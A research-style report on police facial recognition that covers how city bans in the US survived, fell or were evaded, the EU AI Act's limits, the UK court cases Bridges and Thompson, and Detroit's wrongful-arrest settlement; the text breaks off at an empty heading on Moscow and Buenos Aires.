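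| New Orleans | December 2020 | Police | Reversed in July 2022 |
| Minneapolis | February 2021 | Police | Unconfirmed |
| Virginia | 2021 | Local police | Repealed from July 2022 |
| Baltimore | 2021 | Businesses and city agencies, but not police | Expired at the end of 2022 |
| Milwaukee | February 2026 | Police, by order of their chief | In force in September 2026 |

Of the 15 places, three had a restriction demonstrably in force in 2026, four have lost theirs, and the other eight are uncertain. These numbers are not enough to calculate a survival rate. Most of the uncertain places probably still have their restrictions, because news outlets report repeals but rarely report that a ban is still in force.

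The bans also forbid different things. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reports a Madison police spokesman's statement that officers could still use facial recognition provided by businesses. In Easthampton, Massachusetts, police could use results from another police force, but not from businesses. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition ban for local police with private right of action* describes a stricter law in Portland, Maine, where voters gave residents the right to sue over violations in November 2020.

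### Why some bans fell

New Orleans is the clearest case of a ban being reversed because of fear of crime. Homicide reports there were 67% higher over two years than in the previous two, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). Police Superintendent Shaun Ferguson asked the council to repeal the ban, arguing that "technology is needed to solve these crimes", and the mayor also said it was needed. In July 2022 the council voted to let police use facial recognition again for violent crimes.

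The rise in killings doesn't show that the ban did harm. Ferguson was speaking in the spring of 2022, so the two years began before the ban was signed, and murders were rising across the United States. Portland, Oregon, had record numbers of killings in 2021 and 2022 and kept its ban on businesses. Crime gave opponents an argument, but local politics decided whether they won. One difference may be that New Orleans's ban took a tool away from detectives, who could blame unsolved murders on its absence, while Portland's ban on scanning by shops gave the police no such complaint.

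Virginia reversed itself faster. Its 2021 law barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's authorisation, but left the state police free to use it. The legislature gave that authorisation a year later, in a law from State Senator Scott Surovell that required algorithms to score at least 98% on one of NIST's accuracy measures, with little difference between demographic groups. The state moved from something close to a ban to the kind of regulated use that CSIS's Olivia Shen favoured.

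Reuters named crime and increased lobbying by the technology's developers as pressures on the bans. Lobbying is a plausible cause of the change in Virginia's law, but police and legislators who wanted the technology could have changed the law without help from vendors. Portland's council passed its ordinances despite Amazon's spending on lobbying, so lobbying does not always work.

Bans in California and Baltimore expired. California's law forbade facial recognition on police body cameras for three years, to the end of 2022. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state senate in 2022. CPO Magazine reported that homicides had risen and videos of shoplifting gangs were spreading online at the time. Baltimore's ban, which covered businesses, lapsed without renewal.

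Supporters of an ordinary ban only have to block a repeal, but if the ban has an expiry date, or sunset clause, they have to find a majority for a new law, even if nobody has made a strong case against the old one. Crime mattered in California too, but without the clause the ban's opponents would have needed a majority to repeal it. Sunset clauses are sensible by Collingridge's standard, because they make legislators look again once they know more, but they favour whichever side is content for nothing to pass.

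The backers of California's ban later split. In 2023 Phil Ting, a Democratic state assembly member who had worked on the ban with the ACLU, proposed a bill that would allow police to use facial recognition. The ACLU backed a rival bill to ban the technology on body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

Vermont weakened its ban without repealing it. Reuters described Vermont as the last state with a nearly complete ban on police use until legislators made an exception in 2021 for investigations of child sex crimes. Hartzog and Selinger expect such exceptions to spread. Vermont's law is evidence that even a near-total ban can gain exceptions within a year or so, which counts against their claim that a total ban would last where rules would not.

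### Bans on tools that police did not use

Many of the surviving bans required the police to give up little. Before Alameda, California, passed its ban, an assistant city manager testified that facial recognition was "not something the City of Alameda would be paying for or directly seeking". San Francisco's police had tested the technology but were not using it when the supervisors voted, and Boston's police commissioner told the council that the force did not use it.

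Counting bans in cities where the police had never used facial recognition makes bans look more durable than they are. Suppose 20 cities ban the technology, and the police had used it in only six of them. If three of those six bans fall and the other 14 all survive, then 85% of all the bans have survived, but only half of those that took a tool away from the police. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published a reliable list of which police forces were using facial recognition when their cities banned it. Officials don't always know either, because officers on Clearview's free trials could use it without their force having a contract.

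Early bans may still be worth having, because they take effect before police come to rely on the technology. But they don't test whether a city can take it away from police who already do. New Orleans and Virginia are better tests of that, and both relaxed their bans within two years. San Francisco is a better test now than it was in 2019, because its officers have since asked other agencies to run searches for them, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The officers evidently want the technology, and the city has still not legalised it.

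### Milwaukee

Milwaukee banned facial recognition while its police were using it. On 5 February 2026, after about a year of debate, more than 60 residents came to a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission, a civilian oversight body. The police had been discussing a deal with Biometrica, a company that offered them facial recognition software in exchange for 2.5 million booking and jail photographs.

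Holmes (2026) reported in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* that, under questioning from commissioner Krissie Fung, police leaders admitted the department had kept using facial recognition while drafting a policy to govern it. The department had logged its searches only since 2024. Amanda Merkwae of the ACLU of Wisconsin had requested records of 16 cases that the police had presented as successes. In a handful of them, the police reports did not mention facial recognition, so a defendant might never have learned of the search.

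Less than 24 hours after the meeting, Chief Jeffrey Norman announced that no member of the department could use facial recognition, and dropped the effort to acquire permanent access to it. His chief of staff said the department still thought the technology useful, but that public trust was "far more valuable". The police union said the decision risked shifting danger onto residents and officers.

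The chief's order is easier to undo than an ordinance. It applies only until the department finishes writing its policy, and Norman or a successor could withdraw it without a vote. The commission could not have imposed a ban itself, because Wisconsin's legislature had taken away its power to make police policy. The city council has that power but first used it in June 2026, on a measure about possible abuses by federal immigration agents (Jannene, 2026, *Council Uses Authority To Change Police Policy For First Time*).

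Milwaukee's ban had held for seven months when *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reported that police no longer used facial recognition, although cases that had involved it were still in the courts. Seven months is too short to compare with San Francisco's record. But Milwaukee's police had the technology, believed in it and gave it up under public pressure, which a fatalist would say could not happen.

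### Votes against licence-plate cameras

City councils also voted in 2026 to remove another surveillance technology, cameras that record the number plates of passing cars. Flock Safety, an American company, supplies them to police, who can then search for where a car has been. On 16 November the San Diego council voted 7–0 to end the city's use of them, five months after a majority had voted to keep them. The police had allegedly used the system to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a local advocacy group's copy of a report by the broadcaster KPBS. One councillor had already withdrawn support in October, citing residents' fear of federal immigration raids. Mayor Todd Gloria, who had said a month earlier that limiting the cameras would make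 "life easier for criminals", promised not to veto the decision and to switch the cameras off within 24 hours. The city plans to remove them by 1 February 2027, according to Ludy's *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (2026).

Other votes had less effect. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the council voted eight to three to override the mayor's veto and ban Flock's license plate cameras, but the contract had already expired and the cameras had been off since August, according to Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). Milwaukee's police had given up face searches, but they were still using plate readers and planned to renew their Flock contract. The city's commission put off a vote in November on advising them to stop using the readers.

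San Diego's decision is the best evidence here that a city can remove equipment its police use every day, since it had approved the Flock contract in 2023 and renewed its support several times. It was also the second time the city had ended a camera programme. A decade ago it agreed to spend $30 million on cameras in streetlights, and public opposition ended that programme too, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). The city adopted the Flock cameras a few years later.

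## Whether bans reduced police use or moved it elsewhere

MacMillan (2024), reporting for the *Washington Post*, found that some police officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, which both have bans, had asked forces without a ban to run facial recognition searches for them. The bans probably caused these requests, because the officers would have had little reason to ask if their own force could search. The bans may still have reduced police use overall, if officers requested fewer searches than their own forces ran before.

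### Borrowed searches in San Francisco and Austin

The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the city's supervisors about its officers' requests to outside agencies for facial recognition searches. In May 2020 one officer asked a regional intelligence centre, where police forces pool information, to search for suspects in two robberies and an assault. In June 2021 another officer asked such a centre, and then police in neighbouring Daly City, to identify a stabbing suspect. The department counted four requests and MacMillan counted five searches, apparently because one request covered two crimes. None of the searches produced a match. A San Francisco officer later recognised the stabbing suspect from pictures that the police had circulated.

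The first officer may not have known that the requests were illegal. The ban took effect in July 2019, but the department did not train its staff on it until September 2020. Ignorance is a poor excuse for the second officer, because a January 2021 bulletin had told everyone in the department that getting results from outside agencies was also unlawful. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had broken the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

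The true number of searches may be higher. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported that police had admitted six breaches. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, told MacMillan that police sent fliers with suspects' pictures to other forces, which could search the pictures and send back names without being asked. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory", but the intelligence centre's director said its analysts always pass on any lead they find. San Francisco's ordinance can excuse a match that police did not request, so fliers could produce matches without anyone breaking the ban.

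Austin police got facial recognition results from a suburban department despite a 2020 city council resolution that barred city staff from using the technology or information obtained from it, except with the city manager's approval in an emergency. Police in Leander, about 30 miles away, had a contract with Clearview. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six times to ask for searches, and Leander police sent results without a clear request in at least seven other cases. One Leander officer, whose name had spread among Austin's detectives, ran most of the searches.

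The ban had stopped most searches, but some of the remaining ones led to charges. Austin police identified a man who was later charged with aggravated assault and a 20-year-old accused of armed robbery. The 20-year-old said he was innocent, while prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber.

It is unclear whether the ban stopped most facial recognition searches by Austin's police. MuckRock's *Facial recognition software and marketing* (2019) reported that the police told a member of the public that year that they had no facial recognition software. But Grassroots Leadership's *Civil rights groups call for Austin to ban law enforcement's use* noted that Clearview records obtained by BuzzFeed, which ended in early 2020, listed between 11 and 50 searches by Austin's police. If the true number was 11, the 13 known searches through Leander suggest that the ban changed little. If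 it was 50, use may have fallen by about three-quarters. Either comparison could understate the ban's effect, because police elsewhere were using the technology more each year.

### Minneapolis and the county's search system

Minneapolis has better records because its police ran their searches through the Hennepin County sheriff's office, which counted them. In 2018 a police spokeswoman said the department had no plans to use facial recognition. But the sheriff's records showed that Minneapolis investigators used the county's system 237 times between October 2015 and September 2020, more than any other outside agency, according to the Star Tribune's *Police use of facial recognition technology soars in Minnesota* (2020).

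Minneapolis City Council's *Ordinance No. 2021-006* (2021) was meant to stop the city from getting facial recognition results through the sheriff, who owned the software. Banning city ownership would not have prevented this, so the ordinance makes it unlawful for the city to knowingly "request, acquire, or use" information from facial recognition, whoever runs the search. Staff who receive a result by accident must stop using it once they discover its source, and delete it where the law allows. San Francisco only requires its departments to log such results.

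The ordinance also bars contracts that would give the city access to another organisation's system or help a company improve its own. City staff may still unlock phones with their faces. Any department that wants a further exception must explain why and face a public hearing. The police chief, Medaria Arradondo, objected that nobody had consulted him, according to the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* (2021).

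Unicorn Riot's *Criminal Intel Files Show Facial Recognition, Warrantless Surveillance in Minnesota* examined the county's log of searches from January 2019 to October 2022. Minneapolis police requested searches four and eleven days after the council's vote. The ban became law six days after the vote, so only the second request, in a homicide case, broke it. The log also listed a joint search by Minneapolis and another agency in September 2022.

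| City | Known use before the ban | Known use after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Police had tested the technology but were not using it | 5 searches in 2020 and 2021, no matches |
| Austin | 11 to 50 Clearview searches | At least 13 searches from May 2022 to January 2024, some with matches |
| Minneapolis | 237 searches in five years | A request in February 2021 and a joint search in September 2022 |

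At its earlier average of about four searches a month, Minneapolis would have run about 79 between the start of the ban and the end of the log. If the two known searches were the only ones, the ban cut use by about 97%. There may have been more, because Unicorn Riot also found 16 searches under the name of the city attorney's office, without saying how many came after the ban, and reported that the University of Minnesota's police worked with the city's police on requests. Minneapolis is still the strongest evidence among the three that a ban can reduce police searches rather than just move them.

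The county's totals offer a rough check on whether neighbouring forces took over the work. Outside agencies ran 308 searches in 2019 and 516 in the first nine months of 2020, or about 57 a month in 2020. The log held 1,677 searches in all, which leaves about 850 for the following 25 months, or about 34 a month. If the two sets of records count searches in the same way, use of the system fell. This is evidence against the idea that the suburbs were running Minneapolis's searches for it, although 2020 was an unusual year and some forces may have moved to other software.

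The Minneapolis ordinance has some gaps. A department spokesman said before the ban that officers often shared suspects' photographs with other forces, which might then use whatever software they had. An officer who receives a name from another force without knowing how it was found has not knowingly used facial recognition. The ordinance would be harder to evade if officers had to ask how the name was found. The city also can't keep an unlawful match out of a criminal trial, because its rule against using such evidence covers only proceedings under the city's own jurisdiction. A resident can ask a court to order the city to comply, but only after giving it 30 days to correct the violation.

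Other cities did not stop their police from using facial recognition through partners. Officials in six of 17 cities with bans said their police could still get access to the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, councillor Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing" because the city's police could run searches through the state of Pennsylvania. A police spokesperson later told MacMillan that the department did not use facial recognition.

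### Project NOLA's cameras in New Orleans

In New Orleans, facial recognition searches moved to a private organisation. Police there had used the technology for years even though the city did not allow it, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The council reversed its ban in 2022, but city rules still barred officers from using facial recognition for live surveillance.

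Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, had already installed thousands of cameras on bars, hotels and homes, and more than 200 of them could recognise faces. From about 2023, these cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people, and an app sent possible matches to officers' phones (French, 2025). The police did not own the cameras or run the software, but the alerts gave officers the benefit of a live system that the city's rules did not allow them to have.

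A *Washington Post* investigation made the arrangement public in May 2025. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had suspended the alerts the month before, after the newspaper asked questions, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025). The suspension first covered the district that includes the French Quarter, then the whole city a few weeks later. But when ten men escaped from the city's jail on 16 May, the police used Project NOLA's cameras in the manhunt, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

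Kirkpatrick had concluded that the alerts probably broke the 2022 ordinance. She asked the council to change the law, citing the escape and that January's terrorist attack on Bourbon Street, Biometric Update reported. The proposed ordinance would have let the police or an outside operator run live facial recognition, but not for immigration enforcement or to find people seeking abortions. Its sponsor, Oliver Thomas, withdrew it in August 2025 after several postponements. A spokesperson said it needed further study, including a review of a new state law on federal immigration enforcement.

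That left the 2022 limits in place and Project NOLA still operating. In December 2025 the group's founder described sending law enforcement detailed reports on drug dealing in particular neighbourhoods, according to Michigan Public (2025). Kirkpatrick's suspension applies only to the city's police, so it does not prevent the group from sending matches to other agencies.

Project NOLA's live alerts seem to have begun after New Orleans relaxed its ban, so this was not simply displacement by the ban. The use that moved was live scanning, which the relaxed rules still forbade. Supporters of the cameras credit them with a pronounced fall in crime, according to The Marshall Project (2025), but murders were falling across the United States in those years. The case should also worry supporters of regulated use, because New Orleans had replaced its ban with the kind of rules they favour, and its officers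 got around those too.

### Laws that cover a state or a continent

A ban that covers a wider area leaves police with fewer neighbouring agencies to ask for searches. California's three-year restriction, remembered mainly as a ban on facial recognition in body cameras, also covered the handheld devices that officers used to photograph people in the street. It ended a shared system in San Diego that had run since 2012 and searched 1.8 million mugshots in under two seconds. The city's police used it most, but federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, also had access, according to Techdirt's *California's Ban Of Facial Recognition Tech Killed Off San Diego's Mostly Useless* (2020). If only the city had withdrawn, the other agencies would have kept searching, but the state law removed the system for all of them, at least while it lasted. The law did not restrict ordinary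 searches from a police station's computers.

No agency appears to have kept statistics on the performance of San Diego's facial biometrics system, according to Biometric Update's *Police and ICE facial biometrics system in San Diego shut down*, so nobody can say what the police lost when it was shut down.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or enlarge facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping (mass copying) of faces from the internet or CCTV, which is how Clearview built its database. The ban does not expressly forbid police from searching an existing database.

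Since the same date, the Act has also banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

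Even then, a country must first pass its own law to allow live use, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. London's deployments, with about 17,000 people on a watchlist, would be very hard to fit within these rules.

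The Act deals with two of the evasions seen in the United States. It counts searches after a short delay as live, so police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. Its definition of law enforcement also includes work done on the police's behalf, which could cover a group such as Project NOLA if it acted for them. But the Act does not apply to systems used solely for national security, and a government might stretch that term.

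The Act allows retrospective searches. From August 2026, it was due to require police searching for a suspect to get approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this and the other duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, but left the two bans in place. Until then, national law and data protection law govern most European face searches by police.

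Enforcement has lagged behind the rules. Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But these penalties applied only from August 2025, and many governments missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would impose them. Each country also decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The large European fines against Clearview, between 2022 and 2024, came before the scraping ban and were imposed under data protection law.

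Hungary was an early test of the EU AI Act's limits on live facial recognition. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a march is not one of the crimes listed in the Act, so campaigners argued that live use would be illegal. The government could answer that comparing photographs afterwards was not live use. Huge crowds marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not pursue the marchers, which removed the most obvious test case.

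### Federal agents and Mobile Fortify

American cities can't regulate federal agents, because under the US Constitution federal law overrides local law. ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face or fingerprints and search government databases from a phone. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation that campaigned against the app, said that people can't refuse a scan and that the government keeps the picture for 15 years, even if the person is a US citizen. ICE had previously limited facial recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation, according to Vanderbilt Law School. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that the app had been used in the field more than 100,000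 times.

The limits of a city ban are clearest in Minneapolis. Its ordinance is among the most carefully drafted in the country, but it binds only people who act for the city and expressly yields to federal law. According to the ACLU of Wisconsin, federal agents used Mobile Fortify there on legal observers, peaceful protesters and US citizens. Minneapolis police had run 237 searches in five years, so one federal operation may have scanned far more of the city's residents than its police ever did.

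ICE would very probably have adopted the app even if no city had passed a ban, so this is not displacement. But the app could lead to displacement, because federal agencies have begun to share such tools. In November 2025 Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, provided a facial recognition app for state and local police, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech To Thousands* (2026) reported that by June 2026 ICE wanted to give its own technology to thousands of local officers. A Minneapolis officer who used such an app on city business would break the ordinance, unless a court decided that federal law protected the officer.

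The legal challenges were unfinished in late 2026. Minnesota and Illinois each sued the federal government over the conduct of immigration agents generally, and Mobile Fortify is one of many complaints in both cases. A separate suit in Maine alleges that the government used the app, among other tools, to intimidate people who filmed arrests. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records from the Maine case show how information ICE holds about a person can reach border screening. Biometric Update reported that by June 2026 the government had not published a policy for the app, although members of Congress had asked for one.

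Congress, unlike a city, could bar federal agencies from using facial recognition. In February 2026, when Republicans controlled both houses, Democrats introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would stop ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using the technology. It has not become law.

### Search logs before and after a ban

Most of the uncertainty would disappear if researchers had complete search logs from a city and its neighbours for several years on either side of a ban. They could then estimate the share of use that moved:

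share moved = extra searches run elsewhere / searches the city gave up.

Measuring how much a ban reduced police use, and how much it moved elsewhere, requires a comparison with places the ban did not affect, because police use was growing anyway. In an invented example, a city ran 100 searches a year before its ban and 5 afterwards, while neighbouring forces went from 200 to 240 and similar forces far away increased their searches by 10%. Without the ban, the city would probably have run 110 searches and its neighbours 220. On that estimate, the ban led to 105 fewer searches in the city and 20 more among its neighbours, so about 19% of the city's lost use moved and the rest stopped. Hennepin County's log records the date of each search and the agency that requested it, which would allow a first attempt at this calculation for Minneapolis.

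A serious weakness of the log is that 921 of its 1,677 searches have no case number. Without one, nobody can tell whether a suburban officer was investigating a local crime or doing a favour for a city detective. Elsewhere the records are worse. According to Holmes, it took five months and a threat of legal action for Milwaukee's police to tell the ACLU of Wisconsin that they did not track facial recognition requests. Clearview holds the records of searches made on its system, and a city clerk checking for violations can't see them.

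## What court cases have done to police use

Lawsuits can reveal records that a city clerk never sees. When Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police, the force explained in detail how it used live facial recognition. It had run the cameras on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. On one December day in a Cardiff shopping street, its watchlists held 919 people, including nearly everyone the force suspected of a crime. In eight hours the system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests.

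Bridges won on appeal in August 2020, in the ruling Leslie cited, but South Wales Police was scanning crowds again within about two years.

### What the judges objected to in Cardiff

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The police may interfere with it only if they do so "in accordance with the law" and proportionately, meaning the benefits must justify the effect on people's rights. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal upheld three of Bridges's five grounds.

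He succeeded mainly on the issue of officers' discretion, because the rules gave no clear guidance on where police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The force had listed wanted people and escaped prisoners, but also people who were merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The judges also faulted its data protection assessment, which assumed that the cameras did not infringe Article 8. British public bodies must consider whether a policy might discriminate, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The judges said there was no clear evidence of such bias.

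Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the system's potential benefits, which they thought great, against its effect on Bridges, which they thought minor. They refused to multiply that effect by the number of people scanned, reasoning that a negligible intrusion doesn't become serious because it happens to many people at once. This helps the police, because the judges counted the benefits to everyone but the harm to only one passer-by. Hartzog and Selinger's idea of obscurity suggests, in reply, that mass scanning does a harm no single scan does, because it stops people from moving about a city unrecognised.

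The difference between these grounds decided what happened next, because the force could fix all three of its failures by writing better documents and testing its software. Better documents could not have fixed a finding that scanning crowds was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal declared that the force had acted unlawfully on those three points, and the force did not appeal.

### How South Wales Police returned

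After the ruling, the force stopped its live deployments but continued its retrospective searches, which the case did not concern. It rewrote its policy and, with London's Metropolitan Police, asked the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. It resumed live deployments in 2022, and in May 2023 it scanned the crowds arriving for a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff.

Even the pause in South Wales may have had less to do with the ruling than it seems. The pandemic emptied the streets and put people in masks, and the Metropolitan Police, which had not lost a case, also ran no live deployments between February 2020 and January 2022. If South Wales would have followed the same timetable without the lawsuit, the ruling delayed its return to live use by a few months at most.

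The ruling had lasting effects on how police use the cameras. In national guidance issued in 2022, the College of Policing told forces to set criteria for choosing locations and compiling watchlists. The laboratory's 2023 results showed no significant difference between ethnic groups at a match threshold of 0.6 or higher, but more false alerts for Black people at lower thresholds. London's threshold of 0.64 is above that level, but most of the people wrongly flagged there in the year to September 2025 were Black.

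The Bridges ruling did not limit the size of watchlists. The lists in that case held 400 to 800 people, and the software could take no more than 2,000, which the judges understood as a technical limit rather than one of principle. London's lists are now about twenty times as long as those in Bridges.

### The second English challenge

In February 2024 police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge after a police camera matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Inforrm, a British blog on media and information law, reports that the brother was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted that September.

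Thompson and Carlo lost their High Court challenge on 21 April 2026 (*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, 2026). They argued, as Bridges had, that officers had too much freedom to decide why, where and against whom to use live facial recognition, not that the technology was unlawful in itself. Besides Article 8, they relied on Articles 10 and 11, which protect free expression and peaceful assembly and allow only restrictions "prescribed by law". Both sides agreed that all three articles raised the same issue, whether the policy was clear and predictable enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, so one answer settled all three.

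The judges found that the policy was clear enough. It allows live cameras in three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where there is specific intelligence that a wanted person will be present. For crime hotspots, it lists five categories of people officers may put on a watchlist.

The policy also defines hotspots. The police divide London into hexagons, score each one on three years of crime data, and count those in the top 25% for their part of the city as hotspots. The claimants objected that the police could also draw on "operational experience", which seemed to allow hunches. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data. On protest, the judges gave weight to a rule that officers must consider, before every deployment, whether the cameras might discourage people from demonstrating.

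This makes police decisions predictable but not rare. The hotspot test ranks areas against one another, so about a quarter of the hexagons would still qualify if crime halved everywhere.

### What the High Court did not decide

The claimants did not ask the High Court whether the policy was proportionate, or bring a claim under the equality duty that had helped Bridges. They suggested that police had used one watchlist in two places, which would undermine the force's promise to compile a list for each deployment. The judges accepted that this may have happened, but it concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. According to Inforrm, the judges also declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, calling this speculation. Two months later the force announced fixed cameras for central London.

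The judges rejected the argument that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since Bridges. By Big Brother Watch's count, the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, more than eight times as many as South Wales Police scanned in the whole period challenged in Bridges. The difference matters only if the law measures harm by the total number of scans rather than considering each scan separately.

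Although the claimants lost, their lawsuit had already led the police to change their rules. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, the force agreed to review its policy after the claimants began legal action, and accepted that parts of the old one were not "clearly expressed". The new policy removed broad watchlist categories that had covered victims, people at risk of harm and associates of people on the list. The force also paid Thompson a settlement. This is the claimants' account, but the High Court also described the policy as the product of a review. The police then won partly because the policy they were defending was better than the one that had prompted the claim.

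Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he had decided to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. In the summer the appeal was still only planned.

### What British police did next

According to Pinsent Masons' *Facial recognition ruling opens door to wider police deployment*, lawyers expected the judgment to lead to more deployments. It did, although the Metropolitan Police already wanted to expand. Staff will remotely monitor dozens of new cameras on street furniture in the West End and Soho. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported that the cameras would scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. At 200,000 a day, they would pass London's total for 2025 in three weeks. It will take longer in practice because, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition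 expansion* (2026), the cameras will run only when officers are there to respond.

Oxford Street is also getting permanent cameras. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wanted them as part of a plan to close the street to traffic, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in Oxford Street* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a newsletter digest of press reports, gave December as the date.

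In November the Metropolitan Police began a six-month trial that gives 100 officers phones that can search for a person's face, according to Privacy International (2026). The April judgment does not cover these phones because it concerned only the policy on live cameras. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that people in Britain don't generally have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law. It also said that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of handheld scans in South Wales but only 7% of the population. If so, they were about four times as likely as other residents to be scanned. More accurate software would not close that gap, because it reflects whom officers chose to scan.

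Immigration officers have also begun using live facial recognition cameras. They tested them in November 2025 at Holyhead, the main ferry port for Ireland, and returned in February 2026. The Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement live facial recognition legal mandate* (2025) lists finding people who come back in breach of a deportation order as the main purpose. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Home Office documents described using the cameras for administrative immigration enforcement. The campaign group the3million warned that mistakes in official records could lead officers to flag the wrong people.

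No statute expressly authorises Immigration Enforcement to use live facial recognition. The Home Office's *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0* relies on implied powers in the Immigration Act 1971, which Parliament passed decades before the technology was practical. The mandate also lists the documents that govern the cameras, including a policy, an equality assessment and operating procedures. After *Bridges*, that is roughly what a public body needs to defend itself in court.

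More than six years after Bridges, British police still write most of the rules for their own facial recognition cameras, though the government has promised a law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) opened a consultation that closed in February 2026. In September the Metropolitan Police was going ahead with facial recognition in the West End despite delays to the legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026). In late November campaigners were still asking the police to wait for Parliament.

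### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

American lawsuits over police facial recognition usually follow an arrest rather than a scan alone. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for thirty hours over a theft he did not commit, sued the city in 2021 and settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted new limits on how its detectives use the technology.

Under the agreement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. Before putting someone the software picked out into a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city must also train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and audit every case since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement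 for four years, until mid-2028.

These terms address the weak point in New York's rules, the photo line-up that follows a match. They leave the software itself in use.

There is little public evidence that Detroit has complied with the settlement. The city's three best-known wrongful arrests, of Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, all happened before it. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because wrongful arrests often take a year or more to become public. A proper check would compare warrant applications with search logs to see what else detectives knew when they asked for each arrest.

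### Wrongful arrests since then

In January 2025, the *Washington Post* counted eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* cites three more who have come to light since, for a total of at least 11. The true number is probably higher, because police reports don't always mention the search, as the Milwaukee records showed.

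In one of the most serious cases, police arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting at home in Tennessee. She was charged with bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could prove that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The West Fargo police said that one of their errors was relying on a "partner agency" and its AI tools. As in San Francisco and Austin, detectives had received the results of a search run by another agency, although here a ban was not the reason.

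Vagle argues that such errors recur because people defer to software as if it were an impartial expert. This would explain why written warnings so often fail. The maker of the West Fargo tool had said that police must corroborate its results. In New York, a match is not grounds for arrest, but in 2025 police arrested a man about eight inches taller than the suspect after the victim picked his photograph from a line-up. The Detroit agreement would have restricted that line-up, but it applies only in Detroit.

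Victims' legal options are also uncertain. *Facing State-Created Danger in Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a comment in the *Washington Law Review*, proposes that they sue officers for creating the danger. They would have to prove that the officers took some positive action, were deliberately indifferent to the risk and directly caused the harm. The comment presents this as a limited substitute for legislation. A successful claim would compensate one person and might make other officers more careful, but it would not take the software out of use.

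### Moscow and Buenos Aires

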